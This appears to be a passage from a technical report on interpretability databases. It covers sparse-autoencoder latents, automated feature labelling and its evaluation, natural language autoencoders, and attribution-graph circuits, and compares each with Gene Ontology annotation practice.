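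Another approach is to train one dictionary on several models at once, so that latent 4,232 is the same latent in all of them. A crosscoder does this for two models by reconstructing both sets of activations from one shared list of latent values. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), standard training favours latents that both models can use, because a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error for both. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that crosscoders overestimate how much two models share when the models' activations differ substantially.

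*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of four models into a common format and trains a single SAE on them. For the same input, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. The result was similar for OLMo, whose activations were not used to train the SAE. But the translation may make the models look more alike, so shared latents are not independent evidence that the models had the same features before translation.

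### Artefacts or an ambiguous basis

One reading of these results is that latents are largely artefacts of training. Changing only the random seed replaces a large share of them, and enlarging the dictionary can turn latents for separate concepts into latents for combinations of them. Sensible labels don't rule this reading out, because many latents still got labels that scored well when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing.

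On the other reading, the structure is real but can be divided up in several equally good ways. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so two SAEs can learn different ones without either being wrong. The experiment with random weights is some evidence that at least part of the structure is real. Far fewer latents were stable across seeds in the random model than in the trained one, so the stable latents in the trained model probably reflect something it had learned.

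The readings differ mainly on the unstable latents. If two runs chose different axes for the same structure, a combination of latents from one run should replace a missing latent from the other. Li tested this in the image models by fitting a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the second SAE. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs with low similarity, and at most 11 of them passed. This counts against the simplest version of the second reading, but latents are active only on certain tokens, so two sets can span the same subspace and still be unable to produce the same contributions on the same tokens.

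Stability alone doesn't prove that a latent captures a feature. Two runs from the same seed on the same data would agree almost perfectly, whether or not they had found anything in the model. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with a plain sparsity penalty had fewer than 1% unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less well. It is probably most defensible to treat many stable latents as reasonable candidates for features, and an unstable latent as just a latent until someone finds a group or small subspace that reappears.

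### What a correspondence table should store

Builders can publish matches before deciding which features are the same. They can store what researchers measured and let users decide. The table below shows three kinds of record, using the worked example for the first two.

| Field | Pair | Group | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A1; B1 | A2 and A3; B2 and B3 | A set of latents from each SAE |
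| Measure | Cosine similarity of decoder directions | Cosine similarity of decoder directions | Share of one set's squared length inside the other's subspace |
| Matching method | Hungarian algorithm | All links above the threshold | Main directions of each set, with the number kept |
| Score | 0.92 | 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70 | One share each way, plus the share expected by chance |
| Threshold | 0.8 | At least 0.7 | The minimum share, if there is one |
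| Seeds | Both SAEs | Both SAEs | Both SAEs |

The identifiers would link to the release records, which should already give the training data, hook point and SAE design. Records that compare activity also need to name the text used, because the choice of text can change the result. Suvorikova and colleagues found that the measured mismatch between the same small SAEs was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals.

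Some matches need two scores, one for each direction. Suvorikova and colleagues weight each latent by its average squared value, then distribute one dictionary's weight over the other's so that, overall, it goes to latents as similar as possible. In one example, two latents from different seeds both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but that made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. A single score would hide that the second latent also covered something else.

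Storing every comparison would be wasteful, since there are more than a billion possible pairs of latents between two SAEs of 32,768 latents each. A table could keep the best few candidates for each latent, including those below the match threshold, so that users could apply a different threshold later. It should also list latents for which a search found no good match, so that users can distinguish these orphans from latents that nobody has checked.

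A score like DIOPT's would be easy to add. It could count how many methods support a match, including decoder similarity, encoder similarity, activity on the same text and the effect of removing each feature. The methods would not be independent, because encoder and decoder similarities tend to rise together, and agreement among all of them would not establish common descent. But a count would help users find the strongest matches quickly, and a recommended filter like the Alliance's "stringent" set would spare most of them from choosing thresholds.

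The main obstacle is a shortage of repeated runs. Most dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 come from a single seed, so someone would have to train another SAE before a table could list which latents reappear.

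## Labelling what a feature does and recording the evidence

A correspondence table can pair two latents without describing what either responds to, so a database also needs labels. Its users need to know which labels are based on experiments and which are guesses. Biologists have dealt with the same problem for gene functions since the late 1990s.

### A vocabulary for three databases

The fly, mouse and yeast databases originally described gene functions in different terms, which made genes hard to compare across the three organisms. The databases started the Gene Ontology (GO) in 1998 to fix this. *The Saccharomyces Genome Database* traces the project to conversations between Michael Ashburner of FlyBase, Judith Blake of the mouse database and Mike Cherry of the yeast database. Curators from the three databases then debated definitions on conference calls and tried out the terms on their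 own organisms. By 2000, the yeast curators had applied GO terms to 1,700 genes.

GO's three branches cover molecular activities, places in the cell and larger processes, and relations connect the terms. "Is_a" marks a subtype, as in "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is_a "transcription regulator activity". "Part_of" connects a step to its pathway, or a structure to the organelle that contains it. "Regulates" connects a process to one it controls. A search for a broad term can therefore also return genes that curators filed under narrower ones. *Towards comprehensive annotation of Drosophila melanogaster enzymes in FlyBase*, a review of fly enzymes, gathered its genes this way.

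Aleksander and colleagues report that GO's editors added 768 terms to the vocabulary in about three years and retired 4,173, roughly a tenth of the total. Many of the retired terms were redundant or too specific. Others described what happens when researchers disturb a gene, which may differ from what the gene normally does. These changes can alter the results of any analysis that counts terms, so Aleksander and colleagues ask users to cite the release they used.

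### One annotation of *white*

The FlyBase page for *white*, the eye-colour gene from the first section, includes an annotation about memory. It has the four parts that every GO annotation needs.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gene product | The protein that *white* encodes (gene FBgn0003996) |
| Term | Memory, GO:0007613, in the biological process branch |
| Evidence code | IMP, "inferred from mutant phenotype" |
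| Reference | The paper that reported how the mutants behaved |

A curator read that paper, judged that flies with a faulty copy of *white* remembered less well, and chose the term "memory". Curators at the European Bioinformatics Institute, who annotate proteins from many species, read each paper in full and choose the most specific term it supports, according to EMBL-EBI's *About GOA*. "Memory" is a subtype of "learning or memory", which is a subtype of "behavior", so a search for genes involved in behaviour will also find *white*.

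The evidence code shows how someone reached the conclusion but doesn't guarantee that it's right. Flies without a working copy of *white* see poorly, and poor sight could make them fail a memory test that relies on visual cues. A reader who suspects this has to check the test in the cited reference.

### Experiments and automatic inference

Gene Ontology's *Evidence codes* explains that the codes let users filter annotations, for example to separate experimental findings from inferences based on evolutionary descent. The experimental codes are fairly specific. "Inferred from direct assay" applies, for example, when researchers have stained a protein and seen where it is in the cell. Other codes cover evidence from mutants, physical interactions between molecules, genetic interactions and expression patterns. A parallel set marks results from high-throughput studies, which test many genes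 at once.

The code at the other end is "inferred from electronic annotation", or IEA. Nobody reviews these annotations one by one, although curators usually check the method that produces them. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* lists three main methods. The most productive searches for a sequence pattern shared by a protein family and gives every matching protein the terms curators have attached to the pattern. Another converts keywords from the protein database UniProt into GO terms. The third copies experimental annotations from a gene to its orthologue in a related species. Users generally can't trace an IEA annotation to an experiment.

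The share of annotations with experimental support depends on which species are counted. EMBL-EBI reports that more than 99% of the annotations in its database are electronic, but that database serves UniProt, which includes many organisms that no laboratory studies. GO's main collection is more selective. Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), a notice about the June 19 release, gives a total of 14,736,040 annotations for 171 species. If the number of experimental annotations has stayed near the 1.14 million of July 2025, they make up about 8% of that total. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) gives 8,883,119 annotations for 5,557 species, and on the same assumption the share would be 13%. For genes whose final product is RNA instead of protein, Aleksander and colleagues report percentages calculated on a single basis. About 12% of annotations come directly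 from experiments, 5% are others reviewed by a curator, and 83% are computed.

### Two faults in the record

Curators can only annotate what laboratories publish, so genes that many people study collect more terms. A gene with two terms may have a simple function, or few people may have studied it. By the first version of GO's reviewed set for human genes, experiments had provided annotations for 68% of protein-coding genes. Inference from related genes raised coverage to 82%, and the second version reaches 84%. The same method covers, on average, 78% of genes in vertebrates but 43% in plants. GO has a code for genes where a curator looked for evidence and found none, which at least distinguishes them from genes nobody has checked.

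Errors can also spread between databases, as Temple Smith, who worked with the yeast database in the 1990s, warned. If a curator misreads a paper about one gene, software can copy the mistake to its orthologues, and other databases can import the copies. GO reruns its automatic methods at each release, so a correction should eventually reach its copies, but other databases may keep the error. GO's phylogenetic annotations, which reviewers infer from a family tree of genes, are safer because readers can trace each one to the experiments behind it. The review of fly enzymes started with every kind of evidence and later excluded the electronic annotations that UniProt had computed.

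Language models write nearly all the feature labels in interpretability, but GO's staff have been cautious about using them, for similar reasons. When several ontology projects tried using language models to write definitions, some of the definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. GO also leaves out functions that machine-learning systems predict from protein sequences, because the predictions aren't yet precise enough.

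### How a language model labels a latent

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that Neuronpedia and other projects have adapted. They first ran the studied model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. The choice of text limits which latents can get a label. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents, an average of 15% per layer were never active, but this fell to 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data. A missing label may therefore only mean that someone chose the wrong text, unlike a gap in GO, which usually means that nobody has published on the gene.

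For each latent, the team collected 40 passages of 32 tokens and marked which tokens it was active on and how strongly. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe what the passages had in common. For one latent, the passages included "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and the model described them as words for movement or change, often involving a reversal. The team estimated the cost at $200 for a million latents.

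The passages shown to the labelling model affect the label. Passages with the strongest activity produced short, specific labels that often failed to cover weaker activity. Passages sampled from the whole range of activity produced labels that scored better on average, though some were too vague to be useful. Two methods that Neuronpedia offers, as implemented in *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), show the labelling model only the 5 or 20 passages with the strongest activity, so their labels may be too narrow.

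### Scoring a label on new text

An older way to check a label is simulation, in which a second language model reads the label and predicts how active the latent will be on each token of new text. Researchers then measure how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute. In the simplest, detection, the second model reads the label and a mixture of passages and decides which ones activate the latent. The score is the average of how often it accepts passages that activate the latent and how often it rejects passages that don't.

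Suppose a latent responds to Shakespeare in general, and a model judges 100 passages that activate it and 100 that don't.

| Label | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages accepted | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 80 | 10 | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 |
| *A Midsummer Night's Dream* | 25 | 0 | (0.25 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.625 |
| English text | 100 | 100 | (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.5 |

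The second label is too narrow, and the third contains no useful information, so the model scores no better than guessing with it. But if all 100 active passages had come from the top of the range, and most of those happened to quote *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, the second label would have scored almost perfectly. A detection score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers picked the passages. Paulo and colleagues took ten active passages from each tenth of the latent's range. Researchers also need to leave out the passages that the labelling model saw, because a label can fit those by accident.

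A related test, fuzzing, works on individual tokens. The second model sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. A label that identifies the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature will do better on fuzzing than on detection. The team also had people rate 81 labels against about 700 passages. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

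Checking labels costs far more than writing them. Detection with Llama 3.1 70B cost $588 for 100,000 latents, or about $5,900 for a million. That is roughly 30 times the cost of writing the labels, and simulation cost at least six times as much as detection. These are 2024 prices, and the cost would be much lower now, but the ratio helps explain why someone with a large new dictionary might publish labels without scores.

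### Latents that are easier to explain by their effects

Some latents make little sense as detectors. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. To score labels for such latents, they steered the model and measured whether its output made the label easier to guess:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

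Here p is the probability that a second language model assigns to the label after reading the text. If p is 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the ordinary text, the difference in log p is log(0.02 / 0.005), or about 1.4. Scores are comparable only at the same steering strength, because strong enough steering makes a model repeat a few words, which are very easy to describe. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low fuzzing score can therefore mean that the label describes what activates the latent rather than how the latent affects the model's output.

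In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights, without any passages, to calculate which output tokens each latent promotes. They counted a latent as semantic if its top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". About 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed this test. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection, but the effect on the output seems real. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a similar latent that had failed the test.

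Some of the latents that failed may respond to a topic that spans many different words. Others may do something no topic label can describe, such as helping determine which earlier tokens the next layer uses. Most labels describe only what activates a latent. A latent's record should have separate fields for what activates it, what output it promotes and what it does inside the model, as GO does for a gene product's activity, location and wider process.

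### Explanation types

Neuronpedia already records part of a label's history under an "explanation type". The type *oai_token-act-pair*, for example, identifies a method from OpenAI and gives its author, code and settings. Each label made with the method also lists the language model that wrote it. GO records very similar information for electronic annotations. According to EMBL-EBI, each one has an evidence code for the automatic method, a numbered reference that describes the method, and a field for the specific source, such as the orthologue from which the software copied the annotation.

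Recording which model wrote a label is useful because models can disagree. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled latent 19238 at layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b as responding to calculations about fixed-rate securities. GPT-5 mini, using the same method, labelled it as responding to percentages, especially in financial text. The listing shows the same passage beside both labels, but only the second would lead a reader to expect any activity on a percentage in a weather forecast.

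Two other models disagreed more sharply about latent 1 at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, which lists labels from another method, shows the same phrase from a medical study beside both models' labels. The phrase includes the word "non-consecutively". Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the latent "con", describing the letters, and GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech", describing the subject of the passage. Another label on the page, by OpenAI's o3, begins with part of the model's working notes, which a simple format check would have caught.

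The two methods also differ in how well they are documented. Neuronpedia links to specific lines in a fixed version of the code for *np_max-act-logits*, but refers to the default prompts in the main branch for *oai_token-act-pair*. Those defaults can change, so two *oai_token-act-pair* labels could come from different prompts. An explanation type doesn't show whether anyone tested a label on new passages, steered the model or checked the result by hand. An evidence code would have to include this information, because both methods produce the same kind of evidence, a language model's reading of selected passages.

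Recording how a label was tested becomes more important as the tests get more elaborate. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing labels for a latent and write prompts to decide between them. The agent's labels were better than those written in one attempt, and it left a record of its hypotheses and tests. A database could store that record as the label's reference, much as GO cites a paper.

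### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation directly into a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the studied model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

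At first the two models can't do this, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The team therefore started by training both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for about 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary. An NLA therefore has no numbered units to annotate.

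In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then steered the model by the difference. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

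The descriptions also contain false statements, which the team calls confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be correct. The reconstruction reward does not directly require a description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased, and proposed a different training method that limits the increase. The two results could both be right, because Chen worked with Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, while the Anthropic team measured its own Claude models.

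Good reconstruction may not be good evidence for a description either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a closely related method in which a description was enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations, so a description can evidently identify an activation without containing the information a reader wants.

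NLAs can also label latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the verbalizer a latent's direction instead of a real activation and sometimes got a reasonable label. They write that they have "no idea why this (sometimes) works". They also tried three ways of using an NLA to score existing labels. Turning the label into an activation and comparing that activation with the latent's direction worked poorly. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's description worked better, especially when they used only the description's last paragraph, which in these NLAs happened to describe the token itself.

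The better scores measure whether two labels agree. Agreement is useful evidence because the verbalizer is not given the passages that the first label was based on, but both labels could still be wrong. A database should give NLA labels their own evidence code and not count them as tests on new text.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a model trained to label latents from their directions. Its training examples pair each direction with an existing label. If those labels are too narrow, the model may learn to write narrow labels for dictionaries nobody has examined, much as GO's software can copy a curator's mistake to an orthologue. The project prompts a language model to check a reference label against individual passages, which should catch some of the errors.

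### Free text or controlled terms

Nearly all of these labels are free text, which makes them hard to search. Someone looking for latents about Shakespeare might miss one labelled "Elizabethan drama" and find another that responds to the fishing-reel brand of the same name. GO-style terms would let a search include subtypes and exclude other meanings. They would also make it easier to count latents by topic. Hussein and colleagues needed a language model to name groups of latents before they could report that many concerned programming.

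Shared terms would probably help most with comparing models. An earlier version of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used free-text labels to compare independently trained SAEs and found that those from neighbouring layers were very similar. A similarity score between labels can show this overall resemblance, but counting the latents each SAE has for a topic such as chemical weapons requires somebody to decide which labels belong to that topic.

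Boggust and colleagues partly solved this by restricting the grammar of labels. In their "semantic regexes", a symbol matches an exact string, so the symbol "color" matches only "color". A lexeme matches the forms of a word, so the lexeme "color" also matches "coloring". A field matches a category, so the field "color" matches "red" and "blue". A label can combine these and add a context. For example, the field "color" in the context of politics would match the "Green" in "Green Party" but not the "green" in "green apple".

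These labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two free-text methods. They were also more repeatable. When Boggust and colleagues labelled each of a small sample of GPT-2 latents five times from different passages, semantic regexes gave identical labels 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the free-text methods. The same latent still got a different label about two times in three, and any score that depends on the label could change with it.

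The short form can mislead readers. The field "musician" described a latent that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would reasonably expect the latent to respond to "guitarist" too. Labellers can also put any word inside the brackets, so one might write "musician" and another "singer" for the same latent. GO's editors handle such variation by giving one term an identifier and listing the alternatives as synonyms.

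Nobody seems to have built a general ontology of features yet. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) comes fairly close within a single subject area. It filters out latents for punctuation and general patterns, links the rest when they tend to be active together, and uses transcoders to trace which concepts support others on a given input. These links differ from GO's relations. The latents for "hospital" and "nurse" may often be active together, but neither concept is a subtype of the other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) examines whether SAEs learn subtype relations.

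Critics usually object that an ontology would force human categories onto a model. If the list contains "blue" and "square" but a latent responds only to blue squares, a labeller may choose one term and lose the combination. Latents that direct attention may fit no human category. Free text also consists of human concepts, but it lets a labeller describe something unexpected. Once software has sorted a million latents into a fixed list, the unexpected ones will look like the rest.

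Biologists have repeatedly had to correct their categories, as the 4,173 retired terms show. They could do so because each annotation kept its evidence and reference, which let curators return to the papers and choose a new term. When GO replaced a group of terms for proteins that bind to modified histones (the proteins that DNA winds around), curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand. A latent's record should therefore always keep the free-text label and the passages it was based on. The first controlled terms could cover kinds of evidence and the latent's role, which are easier to agree on than the contents of a model's concepts. For terms describing a latent's subject, builders could borrow from existing vocabularies, as GO does for chemicals. Annotators should be able to record "no suitable term" as a routine answer.

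### One latent annotated in full

The record below is for the reputation latent that Paulo and colleagues found. It includes the kinds of evidence discussed above, and "to add" marks what the people who did the work would need to supply.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Latent | Number 157 in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, 51 of them active per token on average; Gemma 2 9B, layer 32, probably the residual stream; file version to add |
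| Role | Promotes certain output |
| Term | Reputation (provisional, since no shared vocabulary exists) |
| Free-text label | Makes the model produce words associated with reputation |
| Activating examples | Active where the next word is likely to concern reputation; no simple description of the passages themselves |
| Held-out prediction | Detection score 0.6; the exact label tested and the passages to add |
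| Intervention | Activating the latent causes words about reputation; steering strength and intervention score to add |
| Human check | Rating by someone outside the project to add |
| Labelling model | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in the main pipeline; model used for the intervention label to add |
| Source and date | Paulo and colleagues, October 2024 |
| Contrary evidence | A detection score of 0.6 is close to guessing, so a description of the input would be unreliable |

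The detection score and the intervention result need separate entries because they measure different things. Averaging them would make this label look mediocre, when it describes the latent's input poorly and may describe its effect well. GO records contrary findings with a NOT qualifier, which curators add when an experiment shows that a gene product lacks a function people might expect it to have. Similarly, if another group steers latent 157 and sees no words about reputation, the database should keep the original label and add the new result beside it, with its own date and source.

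## Recording circuits so that they can be checked and combined

The record for latent 157 covers a single latent, but a circuit has several parts that work together, so a database also has to record the connections between them. For about twenty years, Gene Ontology (GO) annotations did not record such connections, and readers had to work out how a gene's terms fitted together.

### Linking activities in biology

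*Gene Ontology Causal Activity Modeling (GO-CAM) moves beyond GO annotations* (Thomas, Hill et al., 2019) introduced a format that joins annotations into a network. One example is the human gene NEDD4, whose protein attaches a small tag called ubiquitin to other proteins, often marking them for destruction. When ultraviolet light damages a cell, NEDD4 tags RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes, and the copying stops.

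Six standard annotations cover these facts separately. One gives NEDD4's tagging activity, another places it in the nucleus, and a third gives its negative effect on transcription (the copying). None of them records that NEDD4 reduces transcription by tagging the polymerase. The GO causal activity model, or GO-CAM, adds that connection:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitin-tagging activity | enabled by | NEDD4 |
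| Ubiquitin-tagging activity | has input | RNA polymerase II |
| Ubiquitin-tagging activity | occurs in | Nucleus |
| Ubiquitin-tagging activity | part of | Breakdown of tagged proteins and the cell's response to UV |
| Ubiquitin-tagging activity | directly negatively regulates | RNA polymerase activity |
| RNA polymerase activity | enabled by | RNA polymerase II |
| RNA polymerase activity | occurs in | Nucleus |
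| RNA polymerase activity | part of | Transcription |

Every link needs one or more pieces of evidence of its own, each with a code for its type. If a later experiment showed that NEDD4 tags the polymerase but something else stops transcription, a curator could revise the fifth row and leave the rest alone. When researchers disagree about a mechanism, the database can hold rival models until someone settles the question.

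The causal relations have strict definitions. According to GO's draft *Guidelines for annotating regulation and regulatory processes in GO-CAM*, one activity regulates another only if the mechanism is known and operates under specific conditions, not constantly. The guidelines give an example from the fly pathway that makes GDP-mannose, which cells use when they attach sugars to proteins. The enzyme Gmppb makes GDP-mannose, which binds to a second protein, Gmppa, and causes it to inhibit Gmppb. The model includes both the molecule and the inhibition, so readers can follow the feedback loop. FlyBase's *GDP-MANNOSE BIOSYNTHESIS FROM GLUCOSE* (2026) lists seven genes in the pathway and explains that two similar ones, *Hex-T* and *Hexl*, are absent because nobody has published functional evidence for them.

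Biologists also use curated pathway databases such as Reactome, which records individual binding events and chemical reactions. GO-CAMs leave out much of this detail and show how one activity affects the next. *Reactome and the Gene Ontology* describes software that converts Reactome's normal human pathways into GO-CAMs. Aleksander and colleagues report that the converted models are not yet public. By July 2025, curators had built 1,571 GO-CAMs by hand, including 907 for humans and 67 for the fruit fly.

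Because the models use standard identifiers, curators can join them wherever they share a gene product or a molecule. PomBase, the fission yeast database, has two curators and one developer. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team joined 115 pathways into one "Mega Model". The pathways contain 1,296 gene products, more than a quarter of the yeast's proteins.

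Modelling whole pathways also exposes gaps. PomBase publishes a list of activities that the yeast must have but that nobody has matched to a gene. For example, more than 40 years ago researchers detected an enzyme activity called allantoinase and attributed it to a gene they named *all1*, but no one ever located the gene. Aleksander and colleagues add that, in the combined model, some pathways the yeast appears to need have middle steps that depend on genes it can live without. Either the yeast has an unknown way around those steps or part of the model is wrong.

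### How an attribution graph is made

The closest equivalent in interpretability is the attribution graph. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that makes these graphs using a method from Anthropic. The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders for its layers and one prompt.

The library runs the prompt and uses the transcoders in place of the model's MLPs. A transcoder's output is never exactly right, so the library adds an error node for the difference at each layer and token. It then freezes the attention patterns and the model's rescaling of activations at their values for that prompt. With these fixed, the input to each latent is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. With ordinary transcoders, the contribution of latent s to a later latent t is

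influence = zₛ (eₜ · J dₛ)

Here zₛ is the first latent's value, dₛ is its decoder direction, eₜ is the second latent's encoder row, and J is the frozen path between them. In the example from the first section, zₛ was 2.0 and the part in brackets was 0.3, so the influence was 0.6.

The library traces these influences back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. The user then prunes the graph by choosing how much of the influence to keep. The paper's example code sets this to 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for arrows.

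A person then reads the passages that activate each remaining latent, labels the latent, and merges latents that seem to do the same job into a "supernode". On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", for instance, they might merge several latents that respond to Texas.

To test the resulting hypothesis, the user sets a latent to a new value and observes the output. If the model reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, turning the Texas latents down should make "Austin" less likely.

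Freezing attention makes the arithmetic exact but leaves out part of the computation. The graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to one word instead of another. The research group OpenMOSS has added nodes for attention. Neuronpedia supports these nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, so two graphs on the site can now contain different kinds of node.

### What researchers can save and share

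Circuit-tracer saves the graph as files. The web link to an annotated circuit contains the chosen nodes, the groups and their labels. Software can read the groups from the link and run interventions on them. Neuronpedia offers the same tools to people without their own hardware.

*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced a version of circuit-tracer that works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, provided someone writes a short mapping of where the model's parts are. Neuronpedia could then make graphs for Gemma 3.

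Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, jointly reviewed the method in August 2025. Lin (2025) announced the review and new open transcoders in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. In the review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had written their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B activated latents for Texas and then latents that promote the word "Austin". It also used shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin.

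### Why the graphs don't add up

By the time of the review, people had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. These graphs can't be joined the way PomBase joined 115 pathways to build its Mega Model.

Each attribution graph describes one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but don't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show latents that act like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of numbers. Merging many of these graphs would produce a longer table and might never reveal the helix.

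The nodes also depend on the transcoders, because a second training run may not produce matching latents. The type of transcoder matters too, because one arrow in a graph made with cross-layer transcoders may replace a chain of several arrows in a graph made with ordinary transcoders.

Goodfire's work on GPT-2 shows how much the description of a circuit can change with the method used. An earlier study described how the model completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. Goodfire studied the same behaviour with cross-layer transcoders and found many narrow latents, including one that responds only to years ending in a number close to 11. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The review attributes the narrowness to the way sparse transcoders are trained, so it may reveal little about GPT-2 itself.

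A less obvious problem is that pruning can produce different graphs of the same computation. Suppose five latents supply 50%, 25%, 15%, 6% and 4% of the influence on an output. A user who keeps at least 80% of the influence gets three latents, and one who keeps at least 70% gets two. A latent may be missing from a published graph because it was inactive, because it fell below the pruning threshold, or because the transcoder missed the feature and left its effect in an error node.

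Lindsey and colleagues use a replacement score to measure how much a graph leaves unexplained. The score is the share of influence that traces back to the input tokens instead of to error nodes. One set of GPT-2 transcoders scored 0.72, so about 28% of the influence came from errors. Pruning lowers the score because they count each removed latent's contribution as error, so the full graph's score doesn't apply to the published, pruned graph. They write that in many graphs, error nodes are too prevalent for anyone to trace the important circuits.

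Groups of latents are the hardest part to reuse. Hanna and colleagues describe a label for each group, but no field for why its latents belong together or which latents someone considered and left out. One researcher's "Texas" group might include a latent for Texan cities that another researcher assigns to "Dallas". FlyBase's three-sentence note about *Hex-T* and *Hexl* prevents this kind of confusion.

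### A circuit that researchers tested again

Attention heads avoid some of these difficulties because they are parts of the model itself. Head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is the same object in every study. Wang and colleagues used heads to describe one of the field's best-known circuits, for indirect object identification (IOI). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition (subject-inhibition) heads, which suppress the wrong one.

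Other researchers have built on this circuit. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it as a ready-made test case, along with head 7 in layer 10, which later work identified as a copy-suppression head.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, asked how few heads are enough to carry the answer. They ran GPT-2 small on one prompt but replaced the activations of some heads with those from a second prompt that had a different answer. If the model switched to the second answer, those heads had carried it. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They did the same for five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed from one another only in random seed.

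GPT-2 small needed three heads, as no single head or pair among its 144 was enough. Each of the other five models needed only two. The number needed also depended on how often a set of heads had to succeed. When the threshold was 95%, some of the five needed three heads, and one model went from needing two to needing three and back to two during the second half of its training. Yet all six models performed the task almost equally well, with accuracies of 98.9–99.8%.

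*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for GPT-2 small on what is nominally the same task. The two studies probably used different prompts or different rules for what counts as a correct answer. Readers couldn't see this difference from a circuit record that lists the task only as "IOI".

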